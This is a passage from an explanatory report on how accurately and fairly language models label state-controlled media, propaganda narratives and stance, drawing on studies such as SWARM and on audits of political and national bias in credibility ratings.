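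The untrained models were overly sensitive to particular words. They often flagged a tweet that combined "Ukraine" or "war" with words such as "Nazi", even when it was a news report or criticised the propaganda. Training greatly reduced this problem, but an analyst who prompts an off-the-shelf model does not get that benefit. Larger models may be less easily misled by vocabulary, but this study did not test that.

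### Support for a known narrative

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a document supports a specific Russian narrative. They took 20 narratives from recurring themes in Russian state media and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the Ukrainian army have Nazi ideology?" In January 2024 they searched Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in nine languages, using one neutral and one slanted query for each narrative. They sampled 300 results per language and kept the 2,183 documents whose text they could extract and judge.

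Two trained coders read an English machine translation of each document, and a third settled disagreements. They marked a document as supporting the narrative only if it "clearly and unequivocally" answered yes to the question. Quoting Russian officials without context or a counterargument counted as support. Debunking the narrative, presenting both sides without a conclusion, or discussing something else did not. The coders ignored who had published the document. They found support in 388 documents, or 18 percent.

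Agreement between the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54, below the minimum of 0.67 that Forum AI's researchers set for their source labels. The coders seldom disagreed about whether a document supported a concrete claim, such as that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology. But they disagreed on a quarter of the documents when the narrative was that Russia's economy is stable and can prosper under sanctions. When a third coder had to decide, they found in 62 percent of cases that the document did not support the narrative. The coders' more common mistake was therefore to treat a document that only discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

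| Language | Documents | Share supporting | Coders' alpha | GPT-5-nano F1 | GPT-5.4 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 258 | 18% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| English | 226 | 20% | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| German | 257 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | 218 | 8% | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Polish | 244 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Portuguese | 246 | 17% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Russian | 248 | 36% | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
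| Spanish | 240 | 14% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Ukrainian | 246 | 15% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| All | 2,183 | 18% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The table gives scores for two OpenAI models reading the English translations. Russian scores highest partly because F1 tends to rise when the category is more common, and 36 percent of the Russian documents supported a narrative. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supporting documents and the share of other documents that a model gets right, removes that advantage. The best system for each language had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on Polish, 0.86 on Russian and 0.83 on English. The Hindi results are based on only 17 supporting documents. Translation had little effect, since giving the models the original text changed their overall F1 by at most 0.02.

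GPT-5.4 flagged 69 percent of the documents that supported a narrative, and 73 percent of its flags were correct. That is about 268 correct flags, 99 wrong ones and 120 missed documents. Its total of 367 flags is close to the true figure of 388 only because the wrong flags nearly offset the misses. In a collection where 2 percent of documents supported a narrative, the same error rates would produce about 680 flags per 10,000 documents, although only 200 of those documents would support a narrative.

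The smaller models tended to flag documents that discussed a narrative's topic without supporting the narrative. Many of GPT-5-nano's false alarms involved the claims that Russia protects children from "gay propaganda" and that Western media censor important information, which a news report can cover without taking Russia's side. It more often missed support for narratives about the economy, where writers tended to imply their view.

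Tonneau and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, flagging any page from a list of known propaganda websites. This found only 35 percent of the supporting documents. Of the 251 it missed, 69 percent came from mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had backfired and hurt Europe. More than half of the pages the method flagged, about 180, did not support the narrative in question.

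The researchers conclude that an outlet's identity is a poor guide to what a given page says. A page's support for a narrative is also a poor guide to who published it, because some of the 20 questions are about opinions that people can easily reach on their own, such as whether European foreign policy has double standards or whether the United States seeks global dominance. Tonneau and colleagues state that a positive label does not describe an outlet's editorial position, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.71 does not measure how well it recognises Russian state media.

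### Stance detection

Current models can usually identify a writer's stance, but they have trouble recognising when there isn't one. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 3,006 English examples and 2,584 Chinese ones, each pairing a text with a target. In the Chinese set, the model had to judge the last message in a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 correctly labelled 79 percent of the English examples and 75 percent of the Chinese ones as "favour", "against" or "neutral". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 75 and 73 percent. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning and sent the examples to these two models in batches, so both might do better under other conditions.

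GPT-5.6 made about 655 mistakes on the Chinese conversations, but confused support with opposition in only 35 of them. In the other 95 percent, it either assigned a side to a neutral message or called a partisan one neutral. Assigning a side to a neutral message is especially troublesome for an analyst looking for propaganda, because the model can mistake someone who is only reporting a view for a supporter of it.

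Both models also did worse when the target was a full claim rather than a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.71 for claims and 0.78 for noun phrases. Li, Ning and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions. State narratives are usually claims, so the lower score is more relevant here.

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Jev, an inexpensive model designed to choose between fixed options, matched GPT-5.6 on the English texts at about a fiftieth of the cost. On the Chinese conversations, it scored 15 points lower than GPT-5.6 and confused support with opposition 373 times. The two sets differed in both language and format, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop.

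Models are also less accurate when a text leaves more to infer. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) rates texts on seven sources of difficulty, including irony, missing context and whether the text names the target. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, got about 86 percent of a large group of easy tweets right, but fewer than 40 percent of the hardest. When it made mistakes on easier texts, it tended to attribute opposition to writers who had not expressed any. On the hardest texts, it usually answered that the writer took no stance, even when the writer did.

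Niu and Zhang tried 15 ways of improving answers on the hardest cases, including adding examples, retrieving Wikipedia articles and having several AI agents debate. These often reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Prompting the model to look for implied meaning led to more false attributions, while prompting it to be cautious led to more missed stances. The four models they compared all date from 2024 or earlier, so later ones may handle more of these cases. However, GPT-4o did better overall than GPT-4o-mini and still showed the same pattern.

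Most of these texts were short. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) tested models on Korean news articles. GPT-4o-mini classified stance correctly 59 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 65 percent. Gemini was much better at recognising opposition (F1 of 0.75) than neutrality (0.59) or support (0.58). A news article may quote several people who disagree, and the model has to separate their views from the article's own.

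*PolitiSky24* (2025), a study of American political posts on the social network Bluesky, found that models mistook neutral reports for support when the reports contained positive language. Overall accuracy can hide this error, as well as differences between political sides.

### When an article quotes a claim to rebut it

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented report:

> The Kremlin said on Monday that Nazis command Ukraine's army. As proof, it released a photograph of officers in SS uniforms. The photograph is a still from a 2015 war film.

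| Question | Best answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which techniques appear? | Name-calling, in the Kremlin's statement | Attributing the name-calling to the newspaper |
| Does the report support the narrative that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology? | No | Yes, because it is about that narrative |
| What is its stance on the claim that Nazis command Ukraine's army? | Against, by implication | In favour, or neutral |
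| Who controls the newspaper? | The text does not show this | Russia, because the report repeats a Kremlin claim |

The report never calls the claim false, so a reader has to work out that a still from a film proves nothing about the army and that the newspaper is exposing bad evidence. A model that relies on words such as "Nazis" and "Kremlin" may miss this.

Without the last sentence, the SWARM coders would probably mark the report as supporting the narrative, because it would repeat an official Russian claim without a counterargument. The models' prompt in that study did not include this rule and only told them to answer 1 if the text supported the claim. A model could reasonably decide that a newspaper reporting a Kremlin statement does not support it, and the researchers would mark that answer wrong. Long articles create a similar problem, because the models received only the first 12,000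 characters and missed any later rebuttal.

The Russian state agency TASS and an independent news agency could both publish the shortened report, word for word. A labeller that saw only the text would have to give both copies the same label.

Tonneau and colleagues suggest asking the model to quote the passage that endorses the narrative before it gives a label. In the full report, the only passage the model could pick would be the sentence beginning "The Kremlin said", and a human checker would quickly see that the newspaper was quoting someone else. The researchers have not tested whether this reduces false alarms.

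### The dispute over American data centres

In July 2026, Alethea reported that Russia, China and Iran were amplifying opposition to new data centres in the United States. The updated version, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), says the roughly 700 state-media mentions between January and June averaged about four a day. Alethea also says the opposition is real and foreign governments did not create it. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cites a March Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans, opposed building an AI data centre where they live.

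It is unclear what the 700 mentions are. Alethea uses the figure in one place for outlets "pushing anti-data-center narratives" and in another for "state-media mentions of data centers". The second description could include neutral reports, and treating those as hostile would repeat the smaller models' mistake in SWARM. Alethea also lists Portal Kombat, a Russian-linked network of hundreds of websites, among the state media. If the total includes that network, one article copied across many of its sites could count many times.

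Richards, writing in Tech Policy Press, finds nothing factually wrong with Alethea's analysis but objects to what it implies. He writes that in nearly every example, foreign outlets or accounts translated, reposted or reworked material by American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. Chinese reports about rising electricity bills, for example, covered concerns that the Brookings Institution and the New York Times had already raised. He argues that grouping such reports with fabrications casts doubt on sincere domestic opposition.

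Alethea did not dispute that description. It told Richards that many foreign operations invent nothing, probably because the people behind them have learned that they "do not need to". This is a fair reply, since a government can serve its interests by choosing which true stories to repeat. Alethea also said that its analysis did not try to measure impact. Its original article nevertheless warned that the activity, if left unchecked, could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition".

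If a foreign outlet repeats an accurate American story, the text can't reveal the foreign involvement. An investigator has to look at who published it, who paid for it and how it spread. Alethea accepts this in discussing a candidate for state office who attacked data centres with a Lego-style video like those Iran had used in wartime propaganda. It says that "provenance analysis, not content analysis" distinguishes such cases. Provenance means where the material came from and who was behind it.

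A text-only labeller would have difficulty identifying state propaganda in the dispute over data centres, even if it read every text correctly. China Daily ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", and a resident might make the same complaint at a county meeting. A stance detector should give both the same label. Suppose an analyst collected 70,000 texts opposing data centres, 700 of them from state media. A perfect stance detector would flag all 70,000. If the analyst treated each flag as a sign of foreign control, 99 percent of those conclusions would be wrong.

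*LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family to search 1.26 million social media posts for the themes of foreign influence campaigns. The German researchers instructed the model not to flag ordinary criticism of the government, but it still flagged a post whose author said they would vote for a party only if its platform included "remigration", a slogan for sending migrants away. The human rater saw no sign that the post was more than one person's political opinion.

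The rater checked 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, agreed with 66 of the flags, and found six cases the model had missed. This gives 66 percent precision and 92 percent recall within the sample. The recall figure is misleading because flagged posts made up half the sample but far less than half of all the posts. If the model flagged a tenth of all posts, roughly the share the researchers mention, 1,000 posts would contain 66 correct flags and 54 missed cases, and recall would be 55 percent.

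Schneider and colleagues argue that their next step removes many of the false alarms by grouping similar posts and discarding isolated ones. This may remove unusual opinions, but a popular domestic opinion also produces thousands of similar posts. Their largest group contained 15,379 posts accusing the German government of endangering children by admitting violent migrants, but its size doesn't show whether a foreign state organised them.

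The model also recognised the web address rtde.media as an outlet for RT, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The address was a clue to the source that happened to appear in the text. An auditor could test how much a labeller relies on such clues by removing web addresses and outlet names, then running the same posts again.

People also infer foreign influence from matching arguments. Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) presents some evidence of provenance, including funding records and shared staff among groups financed by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. It also notes that one of those groups opposed US export controls with "the same" argument as an adviser to the Chinese government. The funding records are relevant to whether someone in China influences the group, but the shared argument adds little,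 because an American company that wanted to sell chips to China could make it too.

Such claims can harm the people they describe. Richards reports that Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned Utah data centre, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation suit. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign against American data centres remains thin, and that many wealthy promoters of the theory have invested in AI. In *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, a researcher named Sadek says that Americans are leading the online opposition. The article adds that OpenAI found no sign that the covert accounts it identified had spread their messages widely.

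Alethea does not say in its published methodology that a language model assigned the labels, so none of this tests one. It names Artemis, a platform it markets as "AI-powered". According to Alethea's *The First of its Kind Tool in the Fight Against Disinformation*, the platform uses machine learning to find accounts that appear to act together, which is evidence about the accounts' behaviour. The original article attributes the label "coordinated" to Artemis, while the August update attributes it to Alethea, so readers can't tell how much of the judgement came from software. Neither version explains how Alethea chose its state outlets or what it counted as a mention. An auditor would need the list of outlets and the items to check the figure of 700.

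## Whether errors fall unevenly across political camps and countries

A labeller that is right about 95 percent of outlets can still make most of its mistakes on outlets from one country. Auditors check for this by measuring skew, the difference in error rates between groups of outlets with the same level of state control according to the reference. For independent outlets, skew is the gap between two groups' false positive rates, and for controlled outlets it is the gap between their false negative rates (the share of controlled outlets that the labeller misses).

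### Flag rates and error rates

A model can flag far more Chinese outlets than British ones without being skewed, because the Chinese state controls far more of its country's media. Suppose a model labels 200 outlets from each of two countries, and in both it correctly flags 90 percent of the controlled outlets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the independent ones. It will flag more outlets in the country where more of the 200 are controlled, even though its error rates are the same in both.

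| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 160 | 20 |
| Independent outlets | 40 | 180 |
| Correct flags | 144 | 18 |
| Wrong flags | 2 | 9 |
| Share of all outlets flagged | 73% | 13.5% |

The labeller flags outlets in Country A more than five times as often as outlets in the other country, but its error rates are the same in both, so it is not skewed against either one.

Errors can also be heavily skewed when flag rates barely change. If the labeller wrongly flagged 20 percent of Country A's independent outlets instead of 5 percent, it would add only six flags, raising the share flagged from 73 to 76 percent. But an independent newspaper in Country A would be four times as likely to be falsely labelled as one in Country B.

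Even if the model's error rates are the same across countries, a flag in Country B needs more checking, because state-controlled outlets are rarer there and only 18 of the 27 flags are correct.

Skew is a pattern of errors, whatever the cause. A labeller might miss more Hungarian outlets than Russian ones because its training data contained less about them. It might also seem lenient towards the United States because that data predates the 2025 reclassification of Voice of America's parent agency. An auditor can check for the second cause by scoring the same labels against the 2024 list.

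### Two tests

The first test compares outlets from rival and allied states that are under the same level of state control. To look for leniency towards America's partners, an auditor could compare how often the labeller misses state-controlled outlets from China, Russia and Iran with how often it misses those from Turkey and Qatar. The two groups should be about equally well known, or the comparison will partly measure fame.

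False positives are harder to compare because some countries have few independent outlets. An auditor needs about 140 independent outlets on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5 and 15 percent. State Media Monitor lists fewer independent outlets than that worldwide, so the auditor would have to add private newspapers and newsrooms in exile, and find or make reference labels for them.

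In the second test, the auditor gives the model the same article several times and changes only the name of the outlet. The model's answer should change if the auditor asks who controls the publisher, because the name is the best evidence the model has. It should stay the same if the auditor asks whether the article supports a Russian narrative or what stance it takes, because the text is identical each time.

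Comparing two state-controlled news agencies is a better test of national skew than comparing a state-controlled agency with an independent one. If a model finds more propaganda in an article attributed to China's Xinhua than in the same article attributed to Reuters, it may be responding to state control of Xinhua. State control cannot explain a similar gap between Xinhua and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, which is also state-controlled. The article also has to be one that either agency could plausibly have published, because a model may otherwise react to an odd pairing of article and agency.

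Researchers have run versions of both tests, but mostly on reliability ratings, political statements and choices between articles. How far their results apply to state-control labels depends on whether the same shortcut could cause errors in those labels too.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, ran a test similar to the first one, but for reliability instead of state control. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the text of news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. They began with 7,715 sites but could use only 2,286, because many were inactive or could not be downloaded, and for some, not every model gave a usable answer.

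The models correctly labelled between 85 and 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, where GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled 32 percent as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. To compare errors across political orientations, the researchers drew 40 sites at random from each combination of orientation and reliability, calculated the error rates, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The models consistently mislabelled reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

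This is a gap in false positive rates between groups with the same reference label, which is what an auditor of state-media labels would look for. Its size is uncertain because Loru and colleagues show it only in a chart and the smallest group contained 40 sites. Repeating the draw does not make that group larger. If a model got 30 percent of 40 sites wrong, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points.

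The reference also had only two classes, so a site that narrowly qualified as reliable counted the same as one with a perfect score. If more of the right-leaning sites were borderline, the models would make more mistakes on them even without political bias. Comparing sites with similar NewsGuard scores would remove this problem.

Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often appear together in training data. When they asked the models which words on a homepage had determined the rating, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" came up often for sites rated unreliable. A propaganda labeller could make a similar mistake. For example, if it had learned to associate criticism of NATO with Russian outlets, it could mislabel an independent newspaper that published the same criticism.

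The models may also have recognised the sites. The researchers told them to judge only what was on the page, in a prompt printed in an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025). But when the models were given just the web address, Gemini's F1 score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. An auditor can therefore tell whether the name or the text caused a wrong label only by changing one and keeping the other the same. The sites in the study all came from five English-speaking countries, so the errors are weak evidence of how models treat foreign state media.

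Evidence of a lean towards left-leaning outlets goes back further. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked models to rate news sites from 0 to 1 using only their web addresses. The final version, from 2025, covers 7,523 sites and nine models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Google and Meta. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models ranked sites similarly, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Their average correlation with expert ratings was only 0.50.

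Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they share training data. If so, they could also share mistakes from that data. An analyst who gets the same answer about an outlet from three models should therefore not treat it as three independent opinions.

To measure political lean, the researchers used 2,683 sites with data on whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. In their default state, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites higher, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant lean.

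Subtracting the experts' rating does not fully separate politics from quality. Experts rated the left-leaning sites higher, so a model that exaggerated the difference between good and bad sites would rate left-leaning sites higher than the experts did and right-leaning sites lower, even if it ignored politics. Yang and Menczer also report the statistical significance of each lean but not its size, and with thousands of sites even a small difference can be significant.

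The clearest result came from adding a sentence to the prompt that assigned the models a political identity. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when told to identify as Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones when told to identify as Democrats. With an Independent identity, five showed no significant lean and four kept a weaker liberal one. The sites and the experts' ratings were the same throughout, so the assigned identity must have caused the change. Assigning a model the role of an American intelligence analyst might also shift its state-media labels, but this experiment did not test national or professional roles.

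Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated much of this design in Bangladesh. They asked nine models to rate the country's 20 most popular news outlets and compared the ratings with those of 32 people connected with journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with the human ratings, similar to the results of the American study.

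According to the study, most of the models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, the party that governed Bangladesh until August 2024. That would be a lean towards a government's supporters, which is more relevant to state media than a lean towards the American left. But the human raters classed only one of the 20 outlets, Prothom Alo, as aligned with the party and the other 19 as independent, and one outlet is too few to estimate an error rate for a group. Two outlets also received a perfect average score from the human raters, perhaps because few raters knew them well enough to rate them.

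### Whether models copy the experts

The apparent lean to the left might come from the expert ratings the models learned from. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* by comparing three models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with those of experts and the public. The expert ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the views of different political camps came from surveys. The table gives the correlations for the American outlets' credibility.

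| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed with the experts far more than with any political camp. The experts agreed much more with Democrats than with Republicans, who tended to trust the outlets the experts rated lower. Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that a model could therefore resemble a Democrat just by following the experts.

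That explanation does not fit the Independents. They agreed with the experts even more than Democrats did, yet their views barely correlated with the models' ratings. Part of the reason may be that the researchers asked the models about factual reporting when comparing them with the experts, but about trustworthiness when comparing them with the public. The figures for the two groups are therefore not strictly comparable, and 27 outlets are too few to settle the question.

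A model's ratings can also correlate highly with the experts' ratings and still be politically skewed. For example, the model could put outlets in nearly the same order as the experts but rate every right-leaning one slightly too low. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare the models' errors on left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that the experts rated equally.

The models may have learned the experts' ratings directly. At least one of the study's rating sources appeared by name in 1.8 percent of GPT-oss's explanations and 0.04 percent of Llama's. If a model has memorised the auditor's reference list, it will repeat any bias in the list, and the audit will count the biased answers as correct.

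### Adding a party's or an outlet's name to a text

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had models label political statements as positive, negative or neutral, and varied the party named in the prompt as the source. The party's name affected the labels. In the earlier experiment they replicated, human coders had shown such a bias only with parties at the political extremes, but the models also showed it with centre-left and centre-right parties.

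This is good evidence that a name can influence a label that should depend on the text. But not every change was necessarily an error, since knowing the party can help a reader understand an ambiguous statement. An auditor could separate the two effects by using statements whose meaning is clear without the name.

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) looked for political differences in stance detection without changing any names. They ran seven models with four kinds of prompt on three collections of political texts. Accuracy varied mainly between the collections, and the choice of model or prompt made little difference. But one collection may contain harder texts than another, so the result is weak evidence of political skew.

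*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using 3,855 news events from AllSides, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. For each event, twelve models had to choose the article that best met journalistic standards. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one condition, showed them in another, and swapped them among the articles in others.

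Showing the models the outlets' names changed their choices considerably. Most models tended to choose articles labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, even when the article came from a right-leaning one. Small models had weaker preferences. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the source can also outweigh the content when models choose what to cite.

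Choosing the best of three articles is a different task from labelling each one. A model that would rate all three acceptable still has to leave two out, so a slight preference for an outlet can decide the choice without changing any label. But the experiment makes it likely that an outlet's name would affect how a labeller interprets the text when it has access to both.

How strongly a model favours some outlets over others depends on how it is tested. Khan and colleagues measured preferences by the spread in how often each outlet beat the others in paired comparisons. The spread would be 0 for a model with no preferences and about 29 percentage points for one that always followed a single fixed ranking. GPT-4.1 Mini had a spread of 28.8 points when asked directly which of two American, European or Chinese outlets had higher standards, but 14.3 when the same names appeared on articles. A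 test that uses names alone may therefore exaggerate how much a name influences the model once it can read the article.

The form of the name also matters. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when the prompt used its ordinary name, but in only 53 percent when the prompt used its account name, "@apfactcheck". An audit should therefore use names as they appear in the analyst's data.

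The comparison of American, European and Chinese outlets cannot show whether a model is biased by country, because the researchers did not match the outlets for state control. The Chinese group includes Xinhua, People's Daily and CGTN, while the American group consists of outlets such as CNN, Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. If a model ranked most of the Chinese outlets lower, the cause might be government control, the country or the model's training data about each newsroom. Matching Xinhua with state-controlled agencies elsewhere would make the comparison useful for an audit of state-media labels.

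### Attributing the same text to different nationalities

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) varied the supposed author's nationality. They had four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral, write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from lockdowns to the sovereignty of Taiwan. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no source, and in others it attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, or an AI model.

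When the statements were given without a source, the models' agreement with them was usually above 90 percent. Attributing the same words to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for statements about politics and international relations, including Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

| Model | Fall in agreement when the author was "a person from China", in percentage points |
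|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.4 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 |
| Mistral | 4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6 |

The models' explanations suggest that they lowered their scores when a statement did not fit the author's country, rather than simply being biased against Chinese authors. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare fell from 95 percent to 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

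Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judge statements on the assumption that people share their government's position. A labeller that made the same assumption might treat a neutral article from a Chinese newspaper as government messaging. It might equally label a dissenting article from the same newspaper unpredictably, because the article would contradict that assumption. The experiment measured agreement, so it cannot show which of these would happen.

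The choice of statements probably increased the effect. The models had written the statements and agreed with nearly all of them when no source was given, so naming an author could lower agreement much more than it could raise it. This can't explain why naming a Chinese author usually lowered agreement more than naming a French or American one. But a fairer sample would include statements that favour the Chinese government, since a Chinese author might raise agreement with those.

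Some topics were exceptions. On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (by 1.5 points). On healthcare, the models were harsher towards American authors. An auditor who tested only one topic could therefore find a bias against China, a bias against the United States, or none.

DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was the harshest towards Chinese authors, which does not support a simple theory that models favour sources from their developer's country. But its answers on Taiwan sometimes matched Beijing's position. When the prompt named no source, DeepSeek's agreement was 92 percent with its own statements about Taiwan's sovereignty and 56 percent with Grok's. Its agreement with one of Grok's pro-independence statements fell from 50 percent to 0 when the prompt claimed that DeepSeek had written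 it, and DeepSeek cited the One-China policy in its explanation.

An audit should test separately whether a Chinese model labels Chinese outlets more leniently and whether it accepts the Chinese government's positions. DeepSeek might label Xinhua as state-controlled but still miss that an article about Taiwan follows the Chinese government's line, because it treats that line as neutral.

### Training data and the language of the question

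State media can also influence a model through its training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied this in most detail for China. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and looked for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the leader or institution.

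Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Even if a labeller identified every one of those sites correctly, removing them from the training data would leave the other 88 percent in place, because the text had spread to other parts of the web.

The researchers then trained an older Meta model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a smaller effect. This suggests that the scripted wording contributed to the change, beyond any effect of the Chinese language or the topics.

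Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, a commercial model, gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. They also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Commercial models asked in those languages described governments more favourably where the state had more control over the media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation has other possible explanations. On the project's website, they repeated the memorisation, Chinese–English and cross-country studies with the newest models available at publication.

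All of this evidence concerns models' answers about governments, not their labels for outlets. But a model could also have learned the Chinese state's description of its own media, and so miss more Chinese outlets when asked in Chinese. An auditor could test this by asking about the same outlets in both languages and comparing the share missed in each.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked every question in a rating task in both English and German, and found little difference. The only significant effect on accuracy was that GPT-oss rated outlets' factual reporting somewhat more accurately in English. It also refused more often in German. But Germany has a free press, so German text is unlikely to contain the kind of coordinated state material that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese text. The comparison therefore does not test whether such material affects labels.

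### Real differences between outlets

A defender of the models could argue that they flag some groups more often because those groups deserve it. Governments control more of the media in some countries than in others, and one political camp's outlets may publish more false stories than another's. A model that flagged every group at the same rate would then be less accurate, and developers who forced equal rates for the sake of fairness would introduce errors.

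This is a sound objection to complaints based only on flag rates. It has less force against Loru and colleagues, who found unequal errors among sites with the same NewsGuard label. The defender would also have to argue that the right-leaning sites with that label were less reliable than the others, or that NewsGuard had been too generous to them. Conservative critics of NewsGuard believe it sets a higher bar for conservative sites. If they are right, the conservative sites that pass should be better than average, and the models' mistakes about them are harder to excuse.

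A real difference between countries can also lead a model to learn a harmful shortcut. Suppose a labeller called every outlet in Country A controlled and every outlet in Country B independent. It would be right about 340 of the 400 outlets, or 85 percent, because the country is good evidence of control. It would also mislabel all 40 of Country A's independent newsrooms. The defender's argument explains why a labeller might learn this shortcut, but the shortcut would still harm those newsrooms.

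To answer the objection, an audit has to compare error rates among outlets at the same level of state control on State Media Monitor's scale. The auditor should repeat the comparison with a second list that other people compiled from their own evidence. If the gap appears with both lists, bias in one of them is an unlikely explanation. If it appears with only one, the auditor should examine the outlets on which the lists disagree before attributing the gap to the model.

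If only the outlet's name changes on an identical article, differences in the writing can't explain a change in the model's label. The change could still reflect something true the model has learned about the outlets, such as that one of them often publishes fabrications. Using several outlets from each country, matched for state control and reliability, makes this explanation less likely. The auditor can also invent outlets, so that the model has no information about them except their country.

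An auditor can test control labels more strictly by using invented outlets. The auditor would describe a broadcaster's funding, ownership, board appointments and record of government interference, then change only the country. The description has to state whether legal protections work in practice, because otherwise a model could reasonably give less weight to a press law in Belarus than to the same law in Norway. If the model then called the broadcaster state-controlled in China but independent in France, it would be relying on the country's name.

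## How the analyst's wording changes the label

A model can label the same outlet differently depending on how the analyst words the prompt. One analyst might ask who appoints the outlet's editors. Another might ask the model to confirm that the outlet spreads propaganda for a hostile government, which makes it obvious what answer the analyst wants. An auditor can measure this effect by testing the same model on the same outlets with differently worded prompts.

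### How assumptions enter a prompt

An analyst's assumptions can enter a prompt in at least seven ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| Route | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A question that presupposes guilt | "Which government is behind this outlet's propaganda?" | The outlet publishes propaganda and a government directs it |
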